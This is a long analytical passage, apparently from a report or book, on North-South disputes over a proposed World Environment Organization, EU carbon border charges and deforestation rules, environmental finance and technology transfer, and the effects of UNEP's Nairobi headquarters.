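Five months after the first shrimp ruling, the WTO's director-general, Renato Ruggiero, called for a World Environment Organization. Speaking at a WTO symposium on trade and environment in Geneva on 15 March 1999, he described the proposed body as "the institutional and legal counterpart to the World Trade Organization".

Ruggiero wanted to take pressure off the WTO. Raghavan, who was hostile to the idea, accepted that Ruggiero was trying to stop governments from using the WTO and its sanctions to set environmental standards. *IISD's Summary report, 15–18 March 1999 (1999)* also records Ruggiero's criticism of unilateral and discriminatory measures, which he thought would never produce strong environmental rules. He agreed with most of the developing countries present on this point.

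The idea of an environmental counterpart to the WTO suggested binding rules and enforceable rulings. Many developing countries thought the existing trade agreements were already a bad deal for them. In one paper, Pakistan, Honduras, Egypt and others complained that rich countries had not opened their markets or provided technology as promised at Rio, and were turning to unilateral measures and environmental conditions instead. A second powerful organization might have imposed more obligations on developing countries before they had seen the benefits of the first.

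Leon Brittan, the European trade commissioner, had suggested the symposium, and President Clinton had endorsed it. Brittan used his speech to promote a new round of trade talks, and the United States wanted environmental questions considered throughout those talks. Developing countries could therefore easily see the organization Ruggiero proposed as part of the same campaign. Its supporters also had to explain why they wanted a new body when UNEP and the treaty secretariats were short of money.

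Munir Akram, Pakistan's ambassador, asked whether Ruggiero would propose a World Development Organization at the next meeting, though Raghavan could not tell whether Akram was joking. India's ambassador, S. Narayanan, opposed both organizations. He said that UNEP was already, in a way, a world environment organization and that the WTO itself should serve development. He also suspected that governments that had failed to get their way in environmental talks were trying again in the WTO.

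The wider discussion was less divided than this suggests. Mexico's trade under-secretary, Luis de la Calle, said the challenge was to separate the environmentalist from the protectionist. Brazil wanted multilateral agreement before any country imposed a trade measure. But Britain, Japan and Portugal also warned about protectionism or unilateral action, and a vice-president of the World Bank said that unilateral sanctions would shift the trading system from rules towards power. The United States insisted on its right to set standards for products entering its market. *U.S. Signals It Will Not Seek Rewrite of WTO Rules* (Strand-Rangnes, 1999) reported that American delegates found "substantial flexibility" in the existing rules. After the shrimp ruling, they had less need for new ones.

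### The case for a body that restrains unilateral measures

Ruggiero's argument went back to the early 1990s. Charnovitz recounts that supporters of free trade hoped then that a better environmental system would encourage governments to use suitable policies instead of discriminatory trade measures. The economist Ford Runge later argued that a global environmental organization could relieve pressure on the WTO.

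If governments used such a body to agree on a standard for fishing nets, an importer would find it harder to defend its own stricter one. Exporters would also have a permanent forum in which to negotiate before they lost a market. Environmental experts could judge whether a ban would help the turtles, which trade lawyers are poorly placed to do.

Both disputes give this some support. A regional agreement settled most of the conflict over dolphins, and the Appellate Body faulted the United States for failing to negotiate with the Asian exporters. In a 1999 paper, India objected to one country imposing its values on others, but not to trade measures within "a genuine MEA" (multilateral environmental agreement). It noted that no member had ever brought a WTO challenge against a measure under such an agreement.

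However, a new organization could also have made trade barriers easier to defend. Brittan wanted to protect trade measures taken under environmental treaties from challenge at the WTO. A WEO that agreed on many more standards would have produced more barriers that exporters could not contest. Developing countries would at least have helped to write the standards behind those barriers, which matters if the alternative is an American court order. It matters less to a small country that lacks the staff to follow the negotiations, or to one that voted against the standard.

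The larger weakness is that a WEO could restrain the United States or the EU only if they gave it the power to do so. The Rio Declaration already contained a principle against unilateral measures, and governments returned to it in 2012. The G77 wanted the Rio+20 document to express "deep concern" about coercive measures that undermined WTO rules. According to Chee's *Renewing political commitment fraught with differences*, the United States and Canada wanted to delete this, and the EU reserved its position. The final text "strongly urged" states to refrain from unilateral trade measures that break international law. Rafalowicz, Raman and colleagues called this a clear prohibition in *Overview of key issues in the Rio+20 outcome document*. That was too hopeful, because the text does not commit a government to give up a measure it considers lawful.

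### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU proposed its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) nine years later, in 2021. European factories must hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit, which raises their costs. The EU feared that production would move to countries without such a system, a problem known as carbon leakage, so it decided to charge imports as well. CBAM covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers had to report emissions from October 2023, and the charge took effect on 1 January 2026.

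The calculation has four steps:

1. The importer works out how much carbon dioxide was released in making the goods. If the foreign factory cannot provide verified figures, the EU uses default values.
2. The importer subtracts an allowance that matches the free permits European producers still get. Under the 2023 law, this allowance shrinks to zero by 2034.
3. The importer also subtracts any carbon price that the producer has paid at home.
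4. The importer buys certificates for the rest, at a price that follows the European permit market.

For example, if making a tonne of steel released two tonnes of carbon dioxide and a permit for each tonne cost €80, the importer would owe €160 before the deductions. The EU exempts importers that bring in less than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year, but it does not exempt the least developed countries.

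European producers face the same carbon price, so CBAM is not simply a protectionist tariff that only foreigners pay. It does conflict with common but differentiated responsibilities, since a steelworks in India pays the same rate as one in Germany. It is also conditionality as well as a trade measure, because it favours one kind of climate policy. India's Carbon Credit Trading Scheme gives tradable credits to companies that cut their emissions below a set level, and Shukla and Shandilya (2026), in *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices*, argued that this may not qualify for CBAM's deduction for carbon prices paid abroad. A country's policy could therefore reduce emissions without earning its exporters a deduction.

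No international court has yet ruled on CBAM. Russia, which is not a member of the G77, brought the test case in May 2025. The EU refused consultations because of the war in Ukraine, and in July 2026 it blocked Russia's first request for a panel. It told other WTO members that CBAM was "non-discriminatory and even-handed" (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026). The WTO set up a panel on 25 September (Ziegler, *Panel to review EU carbon border adjustment mechanism and emissions trading scheme*, 2026). Thailand and 17 other members reserved the right to take part as third parties, according to the Thai business site bangkokbiznews (2026).

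The case may not settle much. The EU says it has suspended its WTO obligations to Russia for security reasons, so the panel could decide the dispute on that ground. The losing side could also appeal to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear full appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. In the shrimp dispute, by contrast, four Asian countries got a final ruling within about two years.

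### Who would lose, and how much

Estimates of the damage vary widely because they assume different things.

The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, modelled an early version of CBAM in 2021, comparing a European carbon price of $44 a tonne with and without a border charge. Adding the charge raised incomes in developed countries by $2.5 billion and reduced them in developing countries by $5.9 billion. Developing countries' exports in the affected industries fell by 1.4 percent, or 2.4 percent at a carbon price of $88. The charge more than halved carbon leakage but cut world emissions by only about 0.1 percent. The loss to developing countries is small, well under a tenth of a percent of their combined output, but the charge shifts income from poorer countries to richer ones.

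In 2023, the African Climate Foundation and the London School of Economics made a much larger estimate, that Africa could lose 0.91 percent of its GDP, or about $25 billion. They assumed a carbon price of €87 a tonne and a charge on all imports, so their estimate is better evidence about an expanded CBAM than about the present one.

The Centre for Science and Environment, a research group in Delhi, calculated in 2024 that the full charge would add about 25 percent to the price of the Indian goods it covers. The total came to only 0.05 percent of India's GDP, because those goods are a small part of a very large economy. A similar charge could do far more harm to Mozambique, whose small economy has relied heavily on exporting aluminium to Europe.

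None of these studies measured what has happened since January 2026. CBAM seems to pose a serious problem for particular industries and a few small economies, but the claim that it will impoverish the South as a whole has little support so far. Smaller firms have trouble with the paperwork as well as the charge. Das (2026), in *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, reported that small Indian steel exporters faced added costs and weaker European demand.

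### The deforestation regulation

The EU's deforestation regulation covers palm oil, soya, timber, rubber, coffee, cocoa and cattle, along with many products made from them. A company that sells these goods in the EU must show that they did not come from land cleared of forest after 31 December 2020. It must collect the coordinates of the plots where farmers grew them, assess the risk and file a statement. The goods must also comply with the laws of the country that produced them.

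The date applies even where clearing the land was legal. Brazil's forest law, for instance, lets landowners clear part of their property, but the EU bars soya from such land if it was cleared after 2020. Many developing countries had defended this kind of national choice since Stockholm. The EU replies that it regulates only what its own consumers buy and treats European foresters and farmers the same way. This is true in law, but Europe grows almost no cocoa, coffee or palm oil, so most of the adjustment falls on exporters in the tropics.

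The regulation became law in 2023, but the EU has twice postponed its application, and it did not yet bind companies in early December 2026. Large and medium-sized firms must comply from 30 December 2026, and most smaller ones from the middle of 2027. The European Commission reviewed the regulation in May 2026 and left its core text unchanged, according to the World Resources Institute's *European Commission Delivers Clear Plan to Advance EUDR Implementation* (2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that simpler procedures should cut compliance costs by about 75 percent compared with the original design, which would help traders more than farmers whose land fails the test.

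An older dispute over palm oil suggests that a legal challenge might work slowly. Malaysia and Indonesia each won WTO rulings that parts of the EU's limits on palm-oil biofuels were discriminatory. The Commission adopted changes in April 2026, but the European Parliament objected in July, so they did not take effect as planned. World Trade Scanner (2026) had reported by March that an arbitrator was to decide how much trade Indonesia could restrict in retaliation. Indonesia's market is large enough to make that threat credible, unlike those of most cocoa exporters.

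### Who now wants a multilateral forum

At UN climate talks in Bonn in June 2026, governments held the first of three planned dialogues on trade. Hong (2026), in *North-South divergences at climate and trade dialogue*, a report for the Third World Network, recorded their positions:

- **India** said that unilateral measures "disguised as climate policy" put heavy costs on exporters and threatened jobs. It argued that developed countries had already used more than their fair share of the carbon dioxide the world can safely emit, and were now taking more of it by forcing others to cut.
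- **China** complained that money would flow from South to North. It compared the measures to raising the price of a ferry ticket to make people cross a river faster, without providing a boat.
- **Brazil** wanted the UN climate convention to give the subject a permanent "institutional home", so that others would not settle it where developing countries were absent.
- **The African Group** objected to the costs of border charges and standards. It also said that rich countries' industrial subsidies left African governments less room for policies of their own.

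A group of countries including India, China and Saudi Arabia warned that climate policy could become "a new form of conditionality, protectionism and economic coercion". The group wanted the measures withdrawn, or compensation in proportion to the damage.

Other developing countries were more cautious. The small island states asked for help in meeting the requirements but did not want the dialogue to address trade disputes. Chile, speaking for a group of Latin American countries, opposed singling out any region. Bhutan pointed out that some landlocked countries are outside the WTO and cannot bring a case there, a problem the larger exporters do not have.

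The EU replied that the dialogue should not undermine any party's "regulatory autonomy". Britain and Switzerland did not want it to examine individual measures or their legality, and Japan questioned whether it was needed. This nearly reverses the positions of 1999. Brazil, China and South Africa now want a multilateral environmental forum to examine trade measures, while the governments that once promoted a stronger environmental body want to limit what it can do.

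The talks have not restrained anyone so far. In November 2026 the COP31 climate summit in Antalya ended without its main political agreement. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, also for the Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blamed the EU's insistence on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. *Carbon Brief's COP31 (2026)* reported that several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text along with the EU and Britain, so the split was not simply between North and South. Governments also failed to agree on the work of the forum where South Africa had wanted the effects of trade measures to be handled.

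India has meanwhile turned to bargaining directly with the EU. An official said in July that the two sides' trade agreement would address CBAM, according to *Deccan Chronicle's India-EU Trade Deal Set to Address CBAM Hurdles, Says Official (2026)*. In October, they agreed to cooperate on carbon markets. Malawi or Bhutan could not expect the same attention and would gain more from common rules.

### Barriers without a world environment body

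The American bans, CBAM and the deforestation regulation all arose without a WEO. Keeping UNEP weak therefore did not protect developing countries from green trade barriers. Opponents of a WEO were right that Northern governments would use environmental policy to control access to their markets, but those governments could do so through their own laws.

The same history weakens the case for a WEO. The EU adopted both measures while it belonged to the WTO and the UN climate convention, and after it had agreed to the Rio+20 text. The climate convention has a clause against using climate policy as a disguised restriction on trade. Another forum for discussion would probably not have stopped the EU. An organization with binding rulings might have, but the EU's position in Bonn makes it doubtful that the EU would have accepted one.

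China, conversely, wants international scrutiny of Europe's border charge but opposed a body that would monitor national environmental policies, including its own. A WEO strong enough to restrain unilateral trade measures would have required both China and the EU to accept outside judgement of policies they regard as their own business.

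## What money and technology were asked for and delivered?

From the beginning, developing countries wanted the North to help pay for stricter environmental policy. UN negotiators use the term "means of implementation" for the money, technology and training that developing countries need to carry out what they agree to. Northern governments usually accepted the principle but rarely named a sum. Their record is best on the ozone layer, where the two sides agreed on a list of chemicals, a way to calculate the cost and a fund they would run together.

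### Additional to what?

Additionality is the demand that environmental finance be added to existing development aid, not taken from it. At Stockholm in 1972, governments recognized in Principle 12 of the declaration that developing countries might need "additional international technical and financial assistance" to pay for environmental safeguards. They also recommended that the North's concern with its own pollution should not reduce aid, but they did not say how much extra money there should be. The new Environment Fund had a target of $100 million over five years, but this money was for UNEP's own programmes, not for cleaner factories in poor countries.

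Governments never agreed on the baseline for deciding whether money was additional. Suppose a donor gives $100 million in aid one year and $110 million the next, with the extra $10 million going to forests. The donor can call the $10 million additional, but the recipient can reply that aid would have risen anyway and that the forest money would otherwise have paid for schools. Nobody can check this without knowing what budget the donor would have passed instead, which can't be observed.

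Many developing countries preferred a fixed baseline for deciding which environmental money was additional. They wanted to count only money above the UN aid target, which is 0.7 percent of a rich country's national income. Few donors have ever reached that target, so by this definition very little of the environmental money since 1972 has been additional.

### The Agenda 21 estimate

At the 1992 Earth Summit, governments adopted Agenda 21, an action plan on subjects from sewage to toxic waste. The summit's secretariat estimated that carrying it out in developing countries would cost more than $600 billion a year from 1993 to 2000. About $125 billion of this would come from abroad as grants or cheap loans, and developing countries would find the rest themselves. These were rough estimates that governments had not reviewed. The $125 billion was close to what donors would have given if they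 had all met the 0.7 percent aid target.

Industrialized donors gave about $61 billion in aid in 1992, or 0.33 percent of their national income. By 1997 this had fallen to about $48 billion, or 0.22 percent. That total covered aid for every purpose, including food and roads, yet it was less than two-fifths of what Agenda 21 was estimated to need. The World Bank's president, Lewis Preston, had proposed an "Earth increment" to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, but donors did not provide it.

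Donors had budget deficits, and the end of the Cold War had removed one of their motives for giving aid. The fall in aid is therefore not evidence that they singled out the environment. In *Greening Aid?* (2008), Hicks, Parks and colleagues found that aid had become greener by the end of the 1990s. But the environment was getting a larger share of a shrinking total, which developing countries had feared since Founex. Aid had recovered to about 0.33 percent of donors' income by 2024, before another round of deep cuts.

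In the largest later promise, made in 2009, developed countries pledged to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. According to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, they raised $83 billion in 2020 and passed the target two years late, in 2022, with $116 billion. About two-thirds of the public money was loans. Donors also reported much of it as ordinary aid, and whether it was additional to existing aid depends on the baseline.

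### The Multilateral Fund

The main exception came before Agenda 21, under the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to cut back on CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first. Both expected to build many more refrigerators, and their CFCs could have undone much of the North's progress.

In London in June 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The United States had opposed new money until shortly before the meeting, and it accepted the fund with a clause making the arrangement "without prejudice" to how governments might deal with other environmental problems.

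The fund pays "incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of using a safer chemical. If a refrigerator factory would cost $10 million to build with CFCs and $12 million without them, the fund can pay the $2 million difference. Negotiators could argue about the figures but knew what they were measuring, whereas Agenda 21 had no comparable test.

An Executive Committee of seven developing countries and seven donors approves the projects, and the two groups take turns chairing it. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs both the double majority and two-thirds of all votes. When all 14 members vote, that means at least ten votes in favour, including at least four from each group. Four developing countries can therefore block a project that the other ten members support, and so can four donors.

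Members seem to have had little need for the voting rule. Jakobeit (2004), in *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*, a paper for Germany's development ministry, found that the committee had always decided by consensus and that each side's early fears had largely faded. Developing countries had wanted one vote per country, as in the UN, while donors had wanted votes in proportion to contributions, as in the World Bank. The double majority gave neither side control, so both had a reason to compromise before a vote.

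According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund accounts for only part of this, since chemical companies developed affordable substitutes and the protocol's trade measures also pressed countries to join. Still, it's hard to see why China or India would have joined so soon without the fund.

But the double majority covers only how the committee spends the money. All the protocol's members set the total every three years, and they can agree on no more than donors will accept. For 2024 to 2026 they approved just under $1 billion, which IISD reported was the largest sum so far. According to the campaign group EIA, the United States later said repeatedly that this was too much and that the committee would probably approve little more than half of it.

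In Kigali in November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Only $360 million of this was new, and the rest was left over from earlier years. During the talks, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the protocol's expert panel had estimated developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The agreed sum was 41 to 57 percent of that estimate.

EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that the Ozone Secretariat called the package adequate, while many delegates complained that it did not match real needs. The unspent $335 million partly supports the American argument, because the fund had more than it could use in the last period. But the work ahead is larger. Most developing countries must cut their use of HFCs, the greenhouse gases that replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals, by 10 percent by 2029. They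 must also almost finish phasing out an older group of refrigerants by 2030. If the experts are right, some of these countries will have to pay for this themselves or miss the deadlines.

### The Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) covers a much wider range of issues than the Multilateral Fund, including biodiversity, climate change, land degradation and toxic chemicals. It grew out of an offer of money from France and Germany in 1989 and started as a three-year pilot in 1991, with the World Bank in charge. The UN Development Programme and UNEP shared the work of carrying out projects. Jakobeit thought donors moved quickly partly to keep control.

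Developing countries and environmental groups objected to the World Bank's role in the Global Environment Facility (GEF). Some also saw the GEF's policy of funding incremental costs as a new kind of conditionality. Under this policy, the GEF paid for the part of a project that benefited the whole world, so a country could get help to protect a rare forest but not to provide clean drinking water. The funding matched the North's environmental priorities more closely than those of poor countries.

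The South had a bargaining advantage in 1992 because donors wanted the GEF to be the financial mechanism for the new treaties on climate and biodiversity. The treaties' members accepted it only as an interim mechanism and insisted that it be reformed. In talks at Abidjan, developing countries tried to move the GEF away from the World Bank and towards the UN, according to Down To Earth's *Caught in legal limbo*. Donors wanted to keep its existing character.

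The talks broke down at Cartagena in December 1993 over how many seats developing countries would get and who would chair the council. France rejected both proposed compromises and said it would reduce its contribution, the same Indian magazine reported in *The global environmental fiasco*. Three months later in Geneva, 73 states accepted the GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility*, which took effect in July 1994.

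The new GEF Council had 32 seats: 16 for developing countries, 14 for developed ones and two for former communist countries. It decides by consensus. If that fails, a motion needs the support of 60 percent of member countries and of countries that provide 60 percent of the money. Developing countries can therefore block a proposal because they are the majority of members, and donors can do so because of their contributions. Unlike the Multilateral Fund's rule, this one gives larger donors more weight than smaller ones.

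Nobody had used this procedure either by 2004. Jakobeit reported that members instead estimated how a vote would go and adjusted the proposal. *Governance of the GEF* (Pérez del Castillo, 2009), an evaluation that drew on interviews with 31 of the 32 Council members, found that the GEF compared relatively well with other international bodies on representation and transparency.

Equal seats did not give members equal influence. The Council met only twice a year, and some developing countries lacked the staff to prepare for its meetings. The World Bank also remained the GEF's trustee and one of the agencies that ran its projects. Developing countries had gained a real share of control over the GEF, but they did not get the UN fund they wanted.

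Developing countries did not gain control over how much money there would be. Dernbach (1993), an American environmental official, considered the GEF a model for future finance even though it depended on voluntary contributions. That dependence has become a bigger problem. In June 2026, after 18 months of talks, the Council endorsed $3.9 billion for the four years to June 2030, which GEF (2026) described as the start of a "final sprint" to 2030. This is 26 percent less than the $5.3 billion donors provided for the previous four years, even before inflation. The total could still rise, since the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 31 May* (2026) called the pledges "initial".

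### What the G77 asked for at Rio+20

Before the 2012 conference, the G77 tried to get specific sums into the final document. It also suspended talks on the green economy until there was progress on finance and technology, according to Lim's *G77 and China table new proposal on finance and technology*. Third World Network's *Tough fight over means of implementation* covered the result. Both accounts are sympathetic to the G77 but quote the texts in detail.

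| Subject | What the G77 wanted | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | More than $30 billion a year from 2013 to 2017, and $100 billion a year from 2018 | No sums |
| Fund | A financial mechanism, possibly with a sustainable development fund | A committee of 30 experts to report on financing options by 2014 |
| Technology | An international mechanism to spread clean technology | UN agencies to identify options for one |
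| Terms | Transfer on concessional and preferential terms | The wording from 2002, which adds "as mutually agreed" |
| Patents | A discussion of how they affect access to technology | Nothing, because the paragraph was dropped |

The United States and Canada said that Rio+20 was not a pledging conference. On 15 June the G77 withdrew its funding figures and instead proposed a process to design a financing mechanism. Canada said it could not consider this either. The EU, Japan, Norway and others were more open to the proposal, and Brazil, as host, found wording that stayed in the text.

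The experts reported in 2014, and their work informed a 2015 UN conference on development finance in Addis Ababa. Governments still had not created a fund on the scale the G77 had proposed, but that year they set up the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, which consists of a team of UN agencies, a yearly forum and a website for finding technologies. The mechanism has the name the G77 wanted, but no large budget for buying licences or equipment.

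The United States repeatedly argued that the world had changed in 20 years. This argument had merit, since China was by then a major exporter of solar panels and hardly needed the same help as Malawi. The G77 replied that help among developing countries could add to Northern finance but not replace it. But because the G77 negotiated as one group, donors could more easily use China's success as a reason to give less to the whole group.

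### Why technology was harder than money

Governments can provide money from their own budgets, but private companies own most of the technology that developing countries want. A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention, usually for 20 years. Since 1995, WTO rules have required most members to grant such patents. The rules allow exceptions, such as letting a local company make a patented product without the owner's permission if it pays the owner.

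India had trouble obtaining technology even under the Montreal Protocol. In the 1990s Indian companies wanted to make HFC-134a, a substitute for the CFCs in refrigerators. The Indian trade expert Jayashree Watal wrote in 1998 that a foreign owner of the technology had asked for $25 million, while the Indian side thought it was worth $2 million to $8 million. Other proposed conditions included foreign control of a joint venture and limits on exports. The Multilateral Fund could help pay for a licence, but it could not make a company sell one at a reasonable price.

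At Rio+20, the G77 wanted to examine how patents affected access to clean technology. According to Third World Network, the United States replied that this would amount to rewriting the WTO's patent rules. It also argued that anything other than voluntary transfer would be coercive and expose American companies to theft of their inventions. The EU, Japan, Australia and Switzerland also wanted to remove references to intellectual property, so the North was much more united on patents than on the financing committee.

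Patents are not always the main obstacle. The American lawyer John Barton studied solar power, wind power and biofuels in 2007 and found that competition between suppliers usually kept patent costs down. In the poorest countries, companies often do not take out patents. A country without engineers, spare parts or credit would gain little from a free licence.

Imported equipment may also be unsuitable. Some replacement refrigerants work less well in extreme heat, so the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, lets very hot countries delay their HFC cuts for certain kinds of air conditioner. A standard European cold store, even if donated, would not solve the problem in farming areas with unreliable electricity. In Kigali in 2026, Madi Sakandé, who heads a refrigeration trade association, wanted solar-powered cold stores for these areas, along with better technical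 training.

China built its solar industry mainly by buying foreign equipment, training its own engineers and subsidizing manufacturers. Few other developing countries could afford to do the same. China's experience suggests that the South was right to link technology to money and training, but that the long argument over patents concerned only part of the problem.

### The Bali Strategic Plan

UNEP's Governing Council addressed training in February 2005 by adopting the Bali Strategic Plan for Technology Support and Capacity-building. Under the plan, which was close to what the South had been asking for, UNEP was to start from what each country said it needed, then help in areas such as environmental laws, pollution monitoring and the handling of chemicals. It was also to encourage developing countries to learn from one another.

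Governments created no dedicated fund for the plan, which relied mainly on the same voluntary contributions as the rest of UNEP's work. UNEP also had few staff in individual countries, while the UN Development Programme had a large network of offices there. UNEP ran training and expanded its regional work, but around 2010 the General Assembly was still calling for the plan's full implementation in its resolutions on UNEP. At the December 2025 session of UNEA, Malawi again stressed finance, training and technology transfer.

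The dispute over "mutually agreed terms" also continued at that session. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a few developed countries wanted to apply the phrase to wildfire technology, and Egypt and Ecuador objected to its use in the ministerial declaration. Removing the phrase would not have helped much, since a supplier could still refuse to sell.

### Who pays for UNEP

Because nearly all of UNEP's income is voluntary, donors influence how much it can do and which tasks it does first. UNEP can spend the Environment Fund, the flexible part of that income, across the programme governments have approved. Donors earmark most of their other contributions for particular subjects or projects. UNEA often gives UNEP a new task "subject to the availability of resources", so a task that interests no donor may never begin.

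Donors can also use money to change how governments run UNEP. In early 1997 Britain and other donors threatened to withhold contributions unless ministers gained more say over the organization. In April the Governing Council created a small committee of ministers and senior officials. Donors got much of what they wanted despite the South's majority on the Council.

Similar complaints came up at UNEA in December 2025. Russia proposed a general fund to pay for all the Assembly's decisions, not only those "favored by developed countries". This would have addressed a long-standing Southern complaint, but the Assembly did not take it up. Brazil wanted developed countries to provide much more money for a resolution on water.

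In the budget negotiations, delegates disagreed mainly about the strategy on which the budget was based. Some wanted UNEA only to "take note" of UNEP's strategy for 2026 to 2029 because they did not accept its positions on climate and plastics. They also objected to UNEP's plans to work with the UN Security Council and Human Rights Council. Other delegates thought advising these bodies was part of UNEP's job.

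UNEA finally approved the strategy without the references to the two councils. It added that UNEP had written the document and that governments had not agreed to all of its terms. It also approved $100 million a year for the Environment Fund for 2026 and 2027. This is only a spending limit, so UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, still had to urge governments to provide the money.

The United States attended the session but rejected its decisions, including the budget, and its delegation said that Washington was reviewing its funding for international organizations. Under UNEA's rules and practice, the rejection did not stop the budget from passing. But if the United States pays less, UNEP will have to cut its work or rely more on the remaining donors, most of them European.

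The other UN members could approve a budget without American support, which suggests that Washington cannot veto everything UNEP does. But the budget guaranteed neither the additional money nor the stronger UNEP that many Southern delegates wanted.

### How unpaid promises affected trust

At Rio+20 the G77 said it was insisting on finance because governments had adopted the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's anti-poverty targets for 2015, without specific funding, and it did not want to repeat the mistake. Developing countries had also seen donors accept Agenda 21 and then cut aid. The G77's explanation is good evidence that earlier shortfalls made these countries more suspicious of new commitments.

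A world environment organization would have raised the same problem, because its members might have taken on new reporting duties and dues immediately, while any extra money depended on later decisions by Northern parliaments. Governments could have reduced the risk by agreeing on the money first, as they did for the ozone layer. Even then, donors would have had to renew the promise every few years, and the Kigali result suggests that they become less generous when budgets are tight.

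A government that disliked outside scrutiny could also use the demand for money as an excuse to refuse, by asking for a sum that donors would never pay and then blaming them when talks failed. This is difficult to tell apart from sincere distrust, because governments make the same statements in both cases. But China and India joined the Montreal Protocol soon after governments created its fund, so at least in that case their demand was not just an excuse.

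The proposed UNEO could have had assessed contributions, which would have made UNEP's income more predictable, but it came with no large fund for developing countries. African states might still have gained from a better-funded UNEP. China, India and Brazil depended less on UNEP's help, so more reliable funding gave them less reason to accept a stronger organization.

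## Why did UNEP's seat in Nairobi matter?

UNEP's location in Africa gave African governments a further reason to be wary of reform. Until 1972 every UN agency had its headquarters in a rich country. Many developing countries saw the choice of Nairobi as a victory for the South, and some later suspected that reformers wanted to move UNEP's important work back to Europe or New York. Hosting UNEP gave Kenya a good deal of influence, but it did less for other developing countries because many of them have no embassy in Nairobi.

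### How Kenya won the headquarters

At Stockholm in June 1972, governments agreed to set up an environment secretariat but left the General Assembly to choose its location. Thirteen countries had offered to host it, six Western and seven developing, according to The Star's *Inside the diplomatic moves that brought UNEP to Nairobi* (2021). The Standard's *How Kenya won battle to host UNEP in Nairobi* lists Geneva, London, Madrid, Mexico City, Monaco, New Delhi, New York, Nicosia, Valletta and Vienna among Nairobi's rivals.

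The practical case for Geneva or New York was strong, because the new secretariat would mainly coordinate the environmental work of other UN bodies, most of which were in Europe or North America. Kenya had been independent for only nine years, and its 1965 bid to host UNIDO had lost to Vienna.

This time Kenya argued that the UN should share out its headquarters more fairly. Its ambassador, Joseph Odero-Jowi, said that no UN agency had its headquarters in the "Third World", and he called on New York, Geneva, London and Vienna to withdraw. He was right about headquarters, although the UN had regional commissions in Addis Ababa, Bangkok and Santiago. The Star repeats a story that Kenya's foreign minister, Njoroge Mungai, expected to lose and flew home before the vote to avoid the embarrassment.

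The UN sent a team to inspect Nairobi. Kaniaru, the Kenyan diplomat who had been at Stockholm, told UNEP that he left for home the same afternoon to meet it. Kenya also won over other bidders, including Mexico and India. Their support was valuable because developing countries had a large majority in the Assembly but could have split it among several of their own candidates.

On 15 December 1972 the UN General Assembly adopted *Location of the environment secretariat* (1972) by 128 votes to none, with four members not voting. The Assembly noted that the headquarters of the UN and its specialized agencies were all in North America and Western Europe, and called for "equitable geographical distribution". It decided to put the secretariat in a developing country, and then chose Kenya. Governments had a report from the Secretary-General on the possible locations, but the resolution does not mention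 cost or convenience.

The wording made the decision a matter of principle for the whole South, and for Kenya it was also a matter of national pride. Mungai later called the decision "a vote of confidence" in Kenya's people and government, according to UNEP (2014). UNEP opened in a Nairobi conference centre in October 1973 and moved two years later to an old coffee farm on the edge of the city, where it still is.

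### Did distance weaken UNEP?

Many people have blamed UNEP's weakness partly on its location. Maria Ivanova, a political scientist who has written a history of UNEP, made this case most carefully. *UNEP in Global Environmental Governance* (Ivanova 2010) treated location as one of three influences on the organization's record, along with its design and leadership.

In a later policy brief, Ivanova explained that distance made it difficult for UNEP to communicate with New York and Geneva, where other UN bodies made their decisions, and with the capitals of its main donors. This was a serious handicap because UNEP had little formal power and relied on regular contact to coordinate other bodies, and in the 1970s a telephone call from Nairobi to Geneva was expensive and often unreliable. UNEP also had problems with security and with recruiting and keeping staff.

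Ivanova thinks UNEP has now largely overcome the communication problem, but only about 40 percent of UN members have diplomatic missions in Nairobi. UNEP's Committee of Permanent Representatives, which oversees its work between the main sessions, consists of ambassadors and other diplomats accredited there. A country without a mission must fly someone in or miss the discussion. Poor air connections within Africa and restrictive immigration rules make the trip harder, even for some of Kenya's neighbours.

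Locating UNEP in Nairobi had the unintended effect of making its work harder for some small, poor states to follow. Nearly every government, including those of such states, has a mission in New York, so a Pacific island could have followed UNEP's work more easily from there. Northeastern University's *Location Effects of the UN Environment Program (UNEP) in Nairobi Kenya*, a summary of Ivanova's work, concluded that the seat had raised Kenya's standing but had not brought the promised increase in input from developing countries.

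In *The Catalytic Conscience*, the German political scientist Steffen Bauer (2007) found that UNEP had more influence than its size suggested because its staff knew a great deal about environmental science and law, and because some of its leaders were good negotiators. Its low rank in the UN and its shortage of money limited that influence. Bauer mentioned its distance from UN headquarters only in passing. He based his findings on five weeks of research at UNEP's Nairobi headquarters in 2003, a visit to its New York office and a small survey of experts.

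UNEP's early successes support Bauer's view. From Nairobi, it brought Israel and Egypt into the talks that produced the 1976 convention on pollution in the Mediterranean, although the two countries had no diplomatic relations at the time. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who led UNEP for much of its early history, was crucial to the ozone negotiations. If distance had been the main problem, UNEP should have done worst in those years, when travel and communication were hardest.

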